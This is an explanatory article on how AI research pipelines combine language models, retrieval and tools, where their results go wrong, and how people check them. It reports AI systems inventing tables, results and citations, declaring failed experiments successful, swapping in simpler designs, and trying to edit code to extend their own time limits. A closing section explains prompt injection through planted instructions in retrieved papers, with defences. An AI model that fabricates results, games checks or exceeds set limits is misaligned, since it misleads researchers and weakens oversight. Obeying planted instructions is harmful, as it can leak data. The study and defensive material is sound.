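# AI in research pipelines: how language models, retrieval and tools are combined, where results go wrong, and who checks and answers for them

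## How an AI research pipeline is put together

An AI research pipeline is a sequence of stages that turns a question into a reported result. Language models do some of the stages, ordinary software or laboratory equipment does others, and people do the rest. At one extreme, a scientist asks a model to summarise a few papers and does everything else by hand. At the other, software proposes the idea, searches the literature, writes and runs the experiments, and drafts the article, and a person looks at the work only after the draft is complete.

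### The parts

Suppose a researcher asks a pipeline how many days earlier cherry trees flower for each extra degree of warmth in spring.

An AI research pipeline is built around a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which fragment of text comes next. It writes sentences and computer code by predicting one fragment after another. It can draw on what it learned in training and on its context, the text it is currently processing. A model could answer the cherry question from training alone, and the answer would read well, but nobody could tell where the number in it came from.

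The usual remedy is retrieval, which means fetching documents or records from a collection so that the model can work from them and not from memory alone. Here the model turns the question into search queries, a search engine returns papers, and the text of some of those papers goes into the context. To run a search, the model writes a short formatted request that names a program and its inputs. Other software runs the program and returns the output as text or data. This exchange is called a tool call, and the same mechanism can run a script, query a database or start a robot arm.

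An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, using tools. After the search, it might write code to match flowering dates with temperature records, run the code, read the error message, then fix and rerun the code until it has a results table with one row per city. It then drafts the article. The software around the model is called the scaffold, or by some researchers the harness. It supplies the instructions, memory and tools, and determines what the model sees at each step. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, count the harness as part of the agent, which is reasonable because it causes failures of its own.

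AI research pipelines differ in detail but tend to share the same basic stages. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, describe these as planning, execution and synthesis (writing), followed in many systems by a review in which a second model criticises the draft.

### What a hand-off loses

Every stage produces artifacts, such as a list of papers, a script, a table or a draft. At a hand-off, one stage passes its output to the next, which usually works from that output alone. In the cherry example, the code drops the years that have no recorded flowering date, and the table does not show how many were dropped. The agent tried three ways of averaging spring temperature, but the table includes only the one it kept. When the model writes the draft, it may have only a paragraph about the table.

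The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI and several universities, carries a machine-learning idea through to a finished paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how its stages pass work to one another. The idea stage produces a structured file with the hypothesis, the task set-up and the measures of success. The experiment stage records code, results and error traces in a journal, which a language model then summarises for the writing stage. The designers see this as a way of tying the paper to the results, but it does so only for what the summary includes.

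The writing model may fill gaps in the summary with invented details. Early versions of the system made up whole ablation tables, which show the effect of removing one component at a time, when nobody had supplied the data for them. In one generated paper, the model listed the hardware as V100 graphics processors. The runs had used H100s, but the model had no way of knowing that.

Instructions can get lost as well as results. Rasheed and colleagues recount a case from an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist. The plan called for cross-validation, a method that repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing, at several settings. Later revisions of the code effectively tested only one setting, but the finished paper still described the wider evaluation. The requirement had appeared only in a passage near the start of a long context, and nothing tied it to the code.

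A reviewing model at the end of the pipeline may not fix this. Rasheed and colleagues point out that such reviewers often have the same evidence as the writer, so they can confirm that a draft is internally consistent and still miss an error made upstream. The AI Scientist's reviewing component reads the finished PDF but none of the experiment logs. Yamada and colleagues designed it this way to match what human referees usually see.

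### Visible and silent failures

Some failures are obvious when they happen, such as a script crashing, a file missing or a search returning nothing. Scaffolds can handle many of these because an error message is text that a model can act on. In the earlier version of The AI Scientist, the scaffold captures the error log, gives it to a coding assistant and allows up to four more attempts at each experiment.

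A silent failure is a wrong result that looks normal and triggers no error message. Suppose the American weather stations in the cherry data report temperatures in Fahrenheit, but the code treats them as Celsius. For those cities, a true effect of four days per degree Celsius would come out as about 2.2 days, which looks unremarkable. The code runs without an error, so the repair loop never starts.

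Wang and colleagues found real cases of this kind when they examined 95 failed runs of systems that combine several agents. In some, an agent passed placeholder text to a tool, such as a dummy phrase in place of the access key for a mapping service, and the tool reported success. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those, the scaffold then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. The people who labelled these runs for a public dataset attributed 21 of the 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinator. This finding is firmer than most in the study because it comes from a mechanical text search of the raw logs.

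### The arithmetic of chained steps

Long pipelines can fail often even when each step is reliable. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and any failure ruins the result, a pipeline of *N* steps succeeds with probability *p*ᴺ. Ten steps at 95% each give 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

If a check after each step catches and repairs four in five errors, the chance that a step leaves an error falls from 5% to 1%. All ten steps then succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰, about 90%.

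| Steps | 95% per step, no check | With a check that repairs 4 errors in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

The chain's chance of success falls below 50% at the fourteenth step without the check and at the sixty-ninth with it. This calculation assumes the "four in five" figure and that the check never spoils good work.

Some evidence suggests that real agents behave roughly like this. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) showed that a one-parameter model fits agents' results on a suite of research-engineering tasks well. The model assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord reads the fit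 as suggesting that longer tasks contain more subtasks, and that failing any one of them can fail the whole task. He leaves open whether other kinds of task follow the same pattern.

Multiplying the steps' success rates relies on two weak assumptions, that the steps fail independently and that every error ruins the result. The Fahrenheit mistake, for example, does no harm if it affects only a city that the analysis later excludes. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the multiplication directly, with 19 models working through chains of up to 20 requests to simulated online services. The models passed the 20-part chains 33 percentage points more often than the product of their success rates on the separate parts predicts. Part of that gap must come from the test's design, since the grading covers only the final answer, the final state and those earlier states on which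 something later depends. Research is similar, though, in that much of the intermediate work doesn't affect the main result.

Excluding chains that no model could pass, 77% of the failing runs in the same test had brought the simulated system to the correct final state and went wrong only in delivering the answer.

Errors can also cluster, which makes the simple formula too optimistic. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) analyses 23,392 task attempts by ten models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, solved 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, but the model solved only 22.2%. The proposed explanation is that errors persist because an agent tends to build on a wrong call or hypothesis. That is plausible, but the shortfall is not general. The ten models together averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on the long ones, where the formula predicts about 34%.

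A single cause can produce a cluster of errors in both the work and the check on it. If all temperatures are wrongly labeled Celsius in an agent's notes, a reviewing model that relies on those notes will approve the cities recorded in Fahrenheit every time. A check expected to fix four in five errors will fix none of this kind, even on a second run.

Later steps can reveal other errors. Comparing the American cities with the Japanese ones, for example, shows that the effect is about half the size. But a pipeline may not act on such a clue. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the end, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Agents responded to trouble in 34 of the 95 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but none of their responses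 fully removed the mistaken belief or state behind the failure.

These figures come from annotations by a language model. There has been no human check on agreement so far, though the model's choice of where the error began fell within one step of the human label in 59% of the runs that could be compared. The sample also contains only failed runs, so it excludes any in which an agent noticed the clue, recovered and succeeded. The study therefore cannot show how often agents catch their own errors, only what happens when they do not.

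Someone planning a pipeline can get a first estimate of its overall success rate by multiplying the success rates of its steps, but running the whole pipeline on questions with known answers gives a better estimate. The calculation is also a reason to add checks that use information the earlier stage did not have, such as the raw data or an outside measurement.

### From Adam to The AI Scientist

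Attempts to automate scientific discovery predate language models. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) traces them to DENDRAL, a 1960s program that worked out chemical structures from mass-spectrometry data, and to later programs such as BACON, which found scientific laws as equations in data that people supplied. Most of these programs did not run their own experiments, but the robot scientist Adam, which the same group commissioned at the end of 2005, did. Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism to generate hypotheses about which genes encode particular enzymes. It then designed growth experiments, ran them with robotic arms and liquid handlers, and analysed the results. It tested 20 hypotheses and confirmed 12. In 2023 chemists described Coscientist, which used a language model to plan and run experiments. In 2024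 The AI Scientist extended the automation to writing the paper, for research done entirely on a computer.

Adam already had a silent failure when it concluded that the gene YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase. The results of its growth experiments, with 11 different nutrients, fit that conclusion. But the gene is also involved in regulating metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model of the yeast cell did not represent that kind of regulation, and more experiments of the same sort would not have revealed the problem.

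The first version of The AI Scientist started from code that people had written for a particular topic, and cost roughly $10 to $15 per paper. A second version writes its code from scratch, explores many variants of an experiment in parallel and keeps the most promising. Outside groups have since audited this version. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in March, describes the system. The Yamada paper is a version of that article with the full supplement.

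In their best-known test, they put three generated manuscripts through peer review, submitting them with the organisers' consent to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One manuscript, which reported a negative result, scored 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it as planned. The other two scored below the threshold.

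Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and that their own internal review judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. At a 70% acceptance rate, three papers of average quality would yield at least one acceptance about 97% of the time. So the result shows that the system can produce a paper that passes for an ordinary workshop submission, which was new, but it provides little evidence of how often the system does so.

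People also made many choices. The three papers came from two pools of ideas, one of 25 and one of 136. For the chosen ideas, the team picked from 30 experimental attempts and 37 drafts, checking among other things whether the code did what the idea required. Nobody edited the text. Yamada and colleagues argue, correctly, that the same papers would still have existed without this filtering, at greater total cost, but somebody would still have had to find them among the rest.

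After the review, the team inspected the code behind the successful paper. The program had drawn its training and test examples at random from the same source without checking for duplicates, so about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set, and a model could do well on the test by memorizing those examples. The reviewers mainly criticized the motivation for the method and the narrow range of experiments. The overlap was not among their main criticisms, and someone reading only the paper would have been unlikely to spot it.

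The designers list many common failures. The system tends to produce similar ideas across runs and often cannot implement the more ambitious ones. Its experiments may compare methods without matching model size or running time. In language-modelling tasks, it sometimes "cheated" by letting information about upcoming text leak into the prediction. It has trouble comparing two numbers, and one paper reported a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement" on a measure where lower is better. It also invents references and misattributes real work. The successful paper credited a well-known type of neural network to the wrong authors. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend it.

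Yamada and colleagues advise against taking the papers at face value and suggest treating them as hints of promising ideas for practitioners to follow up. They also expect many of these faults to fade. The published system used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models in the study produced papers with higher scores. However, those scores came from the system's own automated reviewer, which reads the manuscript but not the code, so it could not have found the duplicated test data either.

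## Deciding what to delegate and specifying the task

The first hand-off in a pipeline is from the researcher to the system. The researcher knows roughly what would count as an answer and has habits, often unwritten, for getting one, but the system has only the instructions and files it receives. The question about cherry trees leaves open which species and cities to include and which months count as spring, even though it sounds precise. An agent can make all of these choices without asking, and a reader of the final table may never learn what they were.

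### What a specification contains

A usable specification covers six things. For the cherry study it might read like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Direction | Estimate how many days earlier cherry trees flower per degree Celsius of spring warming |
| What stays fixed | The flowering records, the list of cities, the definition of a flowering date |
| What the agent may vary | The way it averages spring temperature, the statistical model |
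| Success conditions | The code reproduces a published estimate for one city and accounts for every year it drops |
| Deliverables | A results table, the script that rebuilds it, and the result of every averaging method tried |
| Rules of conduct | Leave the raw files unchanged, spend at most $50, stop and ask if two records conflict |

The agent may see results before it makes the choices left to it. It could then try several spring averages and keep the one with the largest effect, so the deliverables include every version.

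Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, include two specifications that they gave to research agents. One concerns models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. The agent had to build a detector that raises an alarm when such a model becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the correct answers. The specification lists the detector's inputs, allows access to the model's internal workings but not its training data, and leaves the method open. It also requires the detector to exploit something particular to this family of models. Although this requirement was clear, the agent did not meet it. Its final paper recommended a test that uses only a model's predictions and would suit almost any model.

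Adding detail to a task specification does not always help. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, found that naming datasets and software libraries at the idea stage biased their agents towards outdated ones remembered from training, so they moved such details to the execution stage. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it also recommended cutting older instructions that were too prescriptive, letting the model interview the user to draw up the specification, and giving it success criteria to check its results against (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

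A specification needs to include what an experienced person knows but never wrote down, for example that one city's weather station moved to a warmer site in 1961. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes "agent skills" as one way to pass on this knowledge. These are sets of instructions, often in plain text files, for how an agent should do a task and what it should produce. A laboratory can reuse them across projects.

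Some evidence suggests that careful wording improves results. When Mercor (2026), a company that supplies training data to AI developers, rewrote the tasks in its own test of professional work, scores rose overall. Results still varied from run to run. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 56.3% of the tasks in all four attempts, and on some tasks models looked up the information they needed in one run but not in another. One good trial run is therefore weak evidence that a specification is clear.

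The rules of conduct should also define where the task ends. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a round-up of reactions to OpenAI's newest flagship model, Mowshowitz describes a system that solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted and goes beyond the request.

### Which tasks agents finish

The most detailed figures on real research work come from OpenAI, which measures how its own researchers use coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that agents completed, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

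The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from the same report, for technical questions and for building environments. Those two come from coverage of the report by the Russian technology site iXBT (2026).

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
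| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

These success rates cover only the tasks that OpenAI's researchers chose to delegate. As researchers learn what agents are good at, they will delegate more of that work, and the rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. The news site Infobae (2026) reports that OpenAI gives this as a possible explanation for part of the increase. The rate could also understate the agents' improvement if people delegate harder work as the models get better.

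The reported success rates also need careful reading. OpenAI's previous report, in September, counted tasks as successful even when a person had helped. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, according to Fortune (2026). The Rundown AI noted that the success charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Some work that looks complete contains mistakes that take a person substantial time to correct, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) points out.

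OpenAI measures whether an agent completed its assigned work, which is often one step in a project that a person is directing. The usual alternative is benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, but *How close is AI to taking my job*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that they all seem to run into the same bottlenecks. It proposes taking tasks that people regularly do at work, judging how well agents do them, and repeating this to see how fast the agents improve.

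### Handing over a whole research question

Most tests of research agents use tasks that a program can score. Kirgis and colleagues devised a method, which they call a shadow evaluation, for questions that a program cannot score. An agent works on the central question of a finished but unpublished paper, and the people who wrote the paper grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot have memorised the answer and cannot find it online, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

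The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The detector task came from one, and the other was about whether a language model's personality can be split into traits and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. It had $3,000 of credits for model use, a separate budget for graphics processors, its own virtual computer and access to the open web. It could request reviews from three outside AI tools and from a second copy of the model that was given only the finished PDF.

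The agents originally had five days. Both submitted drafts that their own reviewing copy had marked "Weak Reject", so the team gave them a sixth day to improve. People intervened in two other ways, fixing a bug in the scaffold and asking for a more readable rewrite.

The paper on traits scored 2 out of 6, a "Reject", and the paper on the detector scored 1, a "Strong Reject". Engineering failures did not cause the low scores. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, fixed crashing machines and compiled complete papers, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The literature reviews impressed the graders, who found the first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas.

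The reasoning from evidence to conclusion was much weaker. The detector agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The other agent chose its five main traits by hand. It trained the model on text typical of each trait and then measured the trait largely by counting words typical of it, which could make the control look better than it was.

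From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures:

- **Poor judgment of the standard.** The agents dropped ambitious hypotheses after tests on small or synthetic datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings.
- **Uncreative responses to problems.** Across fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing copy never accepted a draft. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
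- **Little backtracking.** The detector agent had rejected all six of its approaches within fourteen hours. It never started afresh, and wrote a paper about the negative result.
- **Poor awareness of resources.** Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. One declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.
- **Instruction drift.** The agent studying traits planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, which would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review.

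The specification required a paper and offered no way to report that the problem remained unsolved. The team acknowledges that this may have pushed the detector agent into writing up a negative result. A specification for open-ended work should allow "not solved, and here is what was tried" as a deliverable.

Some rules were also easy to get around. The scaffold blocked the agents from writing for 48 hours, but another copy of the model could lift the block if it judged the exploration sufficient. A fixed timer or a script that counts pages does not depend on a model's judgment or memory. Instructing the coordinating agent to double-check its helpers did work, and it caught all five cases in which a helper invented or misrepresented results. The team found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a better story.

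To test whether OpenClaw or Claude had caused the failures, the team repeated the detector task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own scaffold. This agent used a real dataset whose contents had shifted over time or between groups, whereas the first had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts, but most of the other failures recurred. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and began scaling up a candidate method only when most of the money was gone. One repeat cannot rule out that a better scaffold would help, but it makes a fault specific to OpenClaw a less likely explanation.

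One objection is that the graders were not blind. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. There is a hint of this in David Africa's review of the paper on traits, where he remarked in an aside that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper" and added that he would leave the comment out of a real review. Kirgis and colleagues concede that the design is not ideal but reply that both papers were unambiguously poor. They released the expert reviews, along with the logs and the generated paper for the study that is now public, so that other specialists can judge.

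The reply is convincing for the verdicts, but less so for the exact scores. A blind reviewer might have scored a point higher, but would still have noticed the excess pages and the leap from a few failed signals to a claim of general impossibility. The AI reviewers, which had no rival paper to defend, raised many of the same criticisms. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the study included no good paper to test whether they would accept one.

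Two questions are a small sample, and both models now have stronger successors. The team's existing views are another reason for caution. In an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, two of its leaders say they are known for a particular position on whether AI will soon automate its own development. They add that they are interested in having "adversarial collaborators" on the core team for future evaluations.

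### Where a person should step in

*NeuriCo* offers a broader but less detailed view of the same problem. The open-source system takes a research idea through literature review, resource gathering, experiments and analysis. Its developers ran it 180 times on more than 60 machine-learning ideas during a 20-week public competition. The agents were good at summarising literature, preparing data and reporting null results honestly. The developers mainly concluded that the agents carry out research well but cannot judge its quality.

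Trehan and Chopra built a pipeline of six agents with as little scaffolding as possible and used it to attempt four machine-learning papers. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

One failed attempt was meant to combine two published methods for planning in simulated worlds. When the training run hit its limits after 1% of its steps, the coding agent replaced the design with a simpler, standard one that could run but no longer tested the idea. The agents also declared success when experiments had plainly failed. Trehan and Chopra traced this to judging results from the agents' own report files instead of the raw logs. Even in the successful attempt, no agent flagged degenerate output until a person looked.

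People chose the four ideas after asking the researchers behind the source papers whether the ideas were feasible. They also prompted the agents during experiments, stopped most of the failing ones, and edited the successful paper twice, partly to tone down its claims. The study made only one attempt at most ideas and used models from 2025, so it cannot show how common each failure is today.

Taken together, these studies suggest putting a person at a few particular points:

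1. Before the expensive experiments, to decide whether the planned test could answer the question.
2. When the agent wants to drop a hypothesis or simplify the method.
3. When the first results arrive, with the raw output open.
4. Before writing starts, to decide whether there is anything to report.

No study here compared pipelines with and without these interventions, so the list is based on where errors occurred. It fits how OpenAI's researchers describe their work. Infobae reports that they credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some developed ideas in conversation with an agent, and one said an idea worked well only after the agent suggested a change.

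Scientists may also want to keep a task for reasons unrelated to success rates. In November 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which builds models and research tools, published *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists. Many said they would hand over time-consuming work such as processing large datasets, writing code, documenting procedures and routine administration. Besides the answer, they want to check which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the requested method, and which files it opened. Ai2 groups their concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. A correct result may still be unusable if nobody can inspect how the agent reached it, or if the agent read confidential data without permission. The task specification should therefore include limits on data access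 in its rules of conduct and a trace log in its list of deliverables.

The scientists disagreed about what to delegate to AI. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) describes a biologist who would not use AI to generate research ideas and an anthropologist who was open to automating routine descriptions of methods and results. Some worried about the effect on learning. An experienced scientist loses little by automating a familiar procedure, but a trainee who never carries it out may not learn to recognise when it has gone wrong. Ai2 calls the study exploratory, and the interviewees came from a network it had already built through surveys, so the study shows the range of opinion but not how common each view is.

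### When delegation pays

A simple rule is to delegate a task when checking the result takes less effort than doing the work. Someone who cannot say how they would check the result should split the task into parts they can check, or do it themselves.

The rule needs one correction, because agents often fail. Suppose a task takes a person *H* hours. Writing the specification takes *S* hours, checking the result takes *C*, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the person does the task after all. Delegation then takes *S* + *C* + (1 − *p*)*H* hours on average, and saves time only when

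*S* + *C* < *pH*.

For a three-hour task at OpenAI's overall rate of 46%, specifying the task and checking the result must together take less than about 1 hour 23 minutes. At 79% the limit is 2 hours 22 minutes, and at 25% it is 45 minutes. The shadow evaluations show why *p* matters. Grading a paper took days, compared with months to write the originals, but neither agent produced an answer worth having. The cost of running the agent also counts. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, at list prices.

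The formula also holds only if the check catches every wrong result. For the three-hour task with a 46% success rate, delegation saves about 53 minutes on average if the specification and the check take half an hour. If the check misses one wrong result in five, about 11% of all attempts leave an error that goes unnoticed at the time. The saving disappears once each of those errors takes more than about eight hours to untangle later, on top of the time needed to redo the task.

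A quick check makes a task easier to delegate, but it can mislead badly if it measures the wrong thing. Suppose a task counts as successful if a new method outperforms an existing one, the baseline. Comparing their scores takes a minute, but the result is useful only if the baseline is working properly. In Trehan and Chopra's pipeline, agents went ahead with testing a hypothesis when the baseline was performing 95% below its established level. Almost any working method would beat a baseline that broken, so the comparison would not show whether the new idea was any good. The specification should require the agent to reproduce the baseline's published score before comparing the two methods.

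## Searching the literature and citing it

Most pipelines search the literature before running any experiment. The cherry-tree study, for example, needs earlier estimates to compare with its own. Getting from a question to a reference takes six steps: forming queries, matching them to papers, ranking the matches, reading, writing the sentence and attaching the reference. A mistake at any step can leave a well-written sentence with a citation that does not support it.

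### Finding the papers

A search for "cherry flowering temperature" will miss papers that instead use "Prunus phenology" or "date of first bloom". Rasheed and colleagues recount how this kind of mismatch undermined an originality check by The AI Scientist. The system presented micro-batching, a standard technique for training models, as its own contribution because simple keyword searches did not connect its wording with the established terms. An empty result can mean either that nobody has done the work or that the query used the wrong words.

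Keyword search finds papers that contain the words in the query, usually giving more weight to rare words. Vector search uses an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The software then compares the query's vector **a** with each paper's vector **b**, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

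cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way. Vector search can find the phenology paper from a query about flowering, but it may miss an exact gene name or station number that a keyword search would catch, so many systems run both.

The search engine ranks the matches, and the scaffold usually passes only the top few to the model. If the limit is ten, a study ranked eleventh has no influence on the draft. Rankings often favour heavily cited papers, and models may add to this bias. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined papers containing references that seemed to be fabricated. The genuine references in those papers tended to be to work by more productive and more cited authors than the references in comparable papers. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody knows which of the genuine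 references a model proposed.

### When similarity search finds the opposite

Suppose the agent needs a paper to cite for the draft sentence "Street lighting makes cherry trees flower earlier". The collection holds two candidates. Paper A tested this exact claim and found that lit trees flowered later. Paper B studied night-time lighting in several kinds of tree, including cherries, and found that they flowered earlier.

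The vectors in this example have only three numbers each, to keep the arithmetic short. The first is how much the text concerns artificial light, the second is how much it concerns cherry flowering, and the third is the direction of the effect, with a positive number for earlier flowering.

| Text | Vector | Cosine with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | (7, 7, 1) | 1.00 |
| Paper A, which refutes it | (7, 7, −1) | 0.98 |
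| Paper B, which supports it | (8, 4, 1) | 0.95 |

For Paper A, the cosine is (49 + 49 − 1) / 99, or 0.98. The refuting paper ranks first because it shares the claim's subject exactly, and the direction of the result barely affects the score.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which have such a clear meaning, but Rasheed and colleagues describe the same effect. A search for "Treatment X reduces symptom Y" returns papers that mention both X and Y, whether they demonstrate the benefit, refute it or study an unrelated mechanism.

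A model that reads Paper A's abstract should detect the conflict. The mistake is more likely to remain if the model writes the sentence first and the software then attaches the best-matching paper. It is safer for the model to read the papers before writing and label each one as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The same weakness is then useful because one search finds evidence on both sides.

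### From the paper to the sentence

The model may receive an abstract, some extracted passages or the full text. An abstract gives the main result but leaves out many of the conditions that produced it. Rasheed and colleagues cite ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials.

In larger systems, text passes through several agents before it reaches the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. In a typical design, a searcher extracts or summarises pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. A judging model compared each agent's sentences with the input that agent had received, so an agent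 was not marked down for mistakes it had inherited.

The study distinguishes four errors. An agent can write something its input does not support, rely on input that has no citation, drop the citation altogether, or keep only some of the citations the sentence needs.

Summaries of single documents contained far fewer mistakes than summaries of several. In a system called MS-Agent, which summarised one document at a time, 0.9% of the sampled summary sentences contained a mistake. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the searcher summarised all the documents returned by a query, and 62% of the sampled sentences contained a mistake. The rate was 71% for AI-Q's researcher, which combines several documents into notes. The systems also use different models, so the number of documents may not explain the whole difference.

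The orchestrator was the source of 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. Most were citation errors, but about 31% of all errors in the reports were statements that the input did not support. The method for tracing errors starts with the last agent and stops when it finds a mistake, so it can miss an earlier agent's mistake behind the same sentence. MS-Agent had a simpler hand-off problem. Its reports sometimes cited the number of an internal note instead of a source.

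Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. On 50 questions, each change raised the share of adequately supported sentences from 64.5% to about 70%. These averages have standard errors of three to four percentage points, so the gain could be due to chance. The extracts also raised citation accuracy from 87.6% to 94.1%, and the evidence for that gain is somewhat stronger.

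### How often citations support the text

Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a citation whose cited sources adequately support them. Citation precision is the share of citations that fit the sentences they are attached to. A report that leaves most of its claims uncited can have high precision and low recall.

In the first round of tests by Hirsch and colleagues, on 20 questions, recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model throughout. TrajectoryKit often invented a precise statistic and attached it to a source that did not contain it. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a standard measure of overall quality, so a report that reads well may not have accurate citations. The judging model is also fallible, and chose the same label as the human annotators for 76% of 50 sampled sentences.

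*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested the citations in reports written by 14 models, checking whether each link opened, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the stated facts. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94–100% of links worked and 81–96% of pages were on topic, but only 39–77% supported the facts. Someone who clicks on a few links and glances at the pages can therefore miss the most common problem.

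Newer models have since replaced these, but newer models did not always score higher in the study. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77% on factual support, and its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 54%. GPT-5.4 also scored lower than GPT-5.2.

More searching did not help either. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models and measured the share of citations that supported the facts:

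| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

They attribute this to models confusing facts from different sources as the amount of material grows. That fits the high error rates Hirsch and colleagues found when agents combined documents. But a longer search may also lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

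The scoring was strict. A citation failed if the judging model was uncertain, and a reference at the end of a passage counted as support for every uncited sentence before it. Other tests have produced higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports results from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a newer test with tasks drawn from real use of the search service Perplexity, the best system reached only 65% for citation quality. Rasheed and colleagues cite a range of 40–80% from another test, DeepTRACE.

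These scores are not directly comparable because the tests use different questions and rules. Even at 94%, a report with 50 citations would contain about three that do not support their sentences.

### Instructions hidden in documents

A model may also follow instructions that someone has planted in a paper or web page it retrieves, because it receives its own instructions and the retrieved text as one stream and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The planted instructions may be in white or tiny letters that a human reader will not notice. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that prompts for AI reviewers have appeared in published papers.

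In a literature search, planted instructions could lead the model to praise one company's trials or leave out a competitor's, and the output would look like an ordinary review. If the agent also has access to private files, email or a command line, the instructions could make it send data to a stranger or change the analysis.

The damage that instructions in a document can do depends on what the agent can do while it reads. One precaution is to give outside documents to a model that has no other tools and returns only a short, structured summary. Another is to keep passwords and unpublished data out of that model's context. Removing invisible text helps a little, but visible text can contain instructions too. The trace log should record every tool call so a person can spot any that are unrelated to the question.

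### Three faults in a reference

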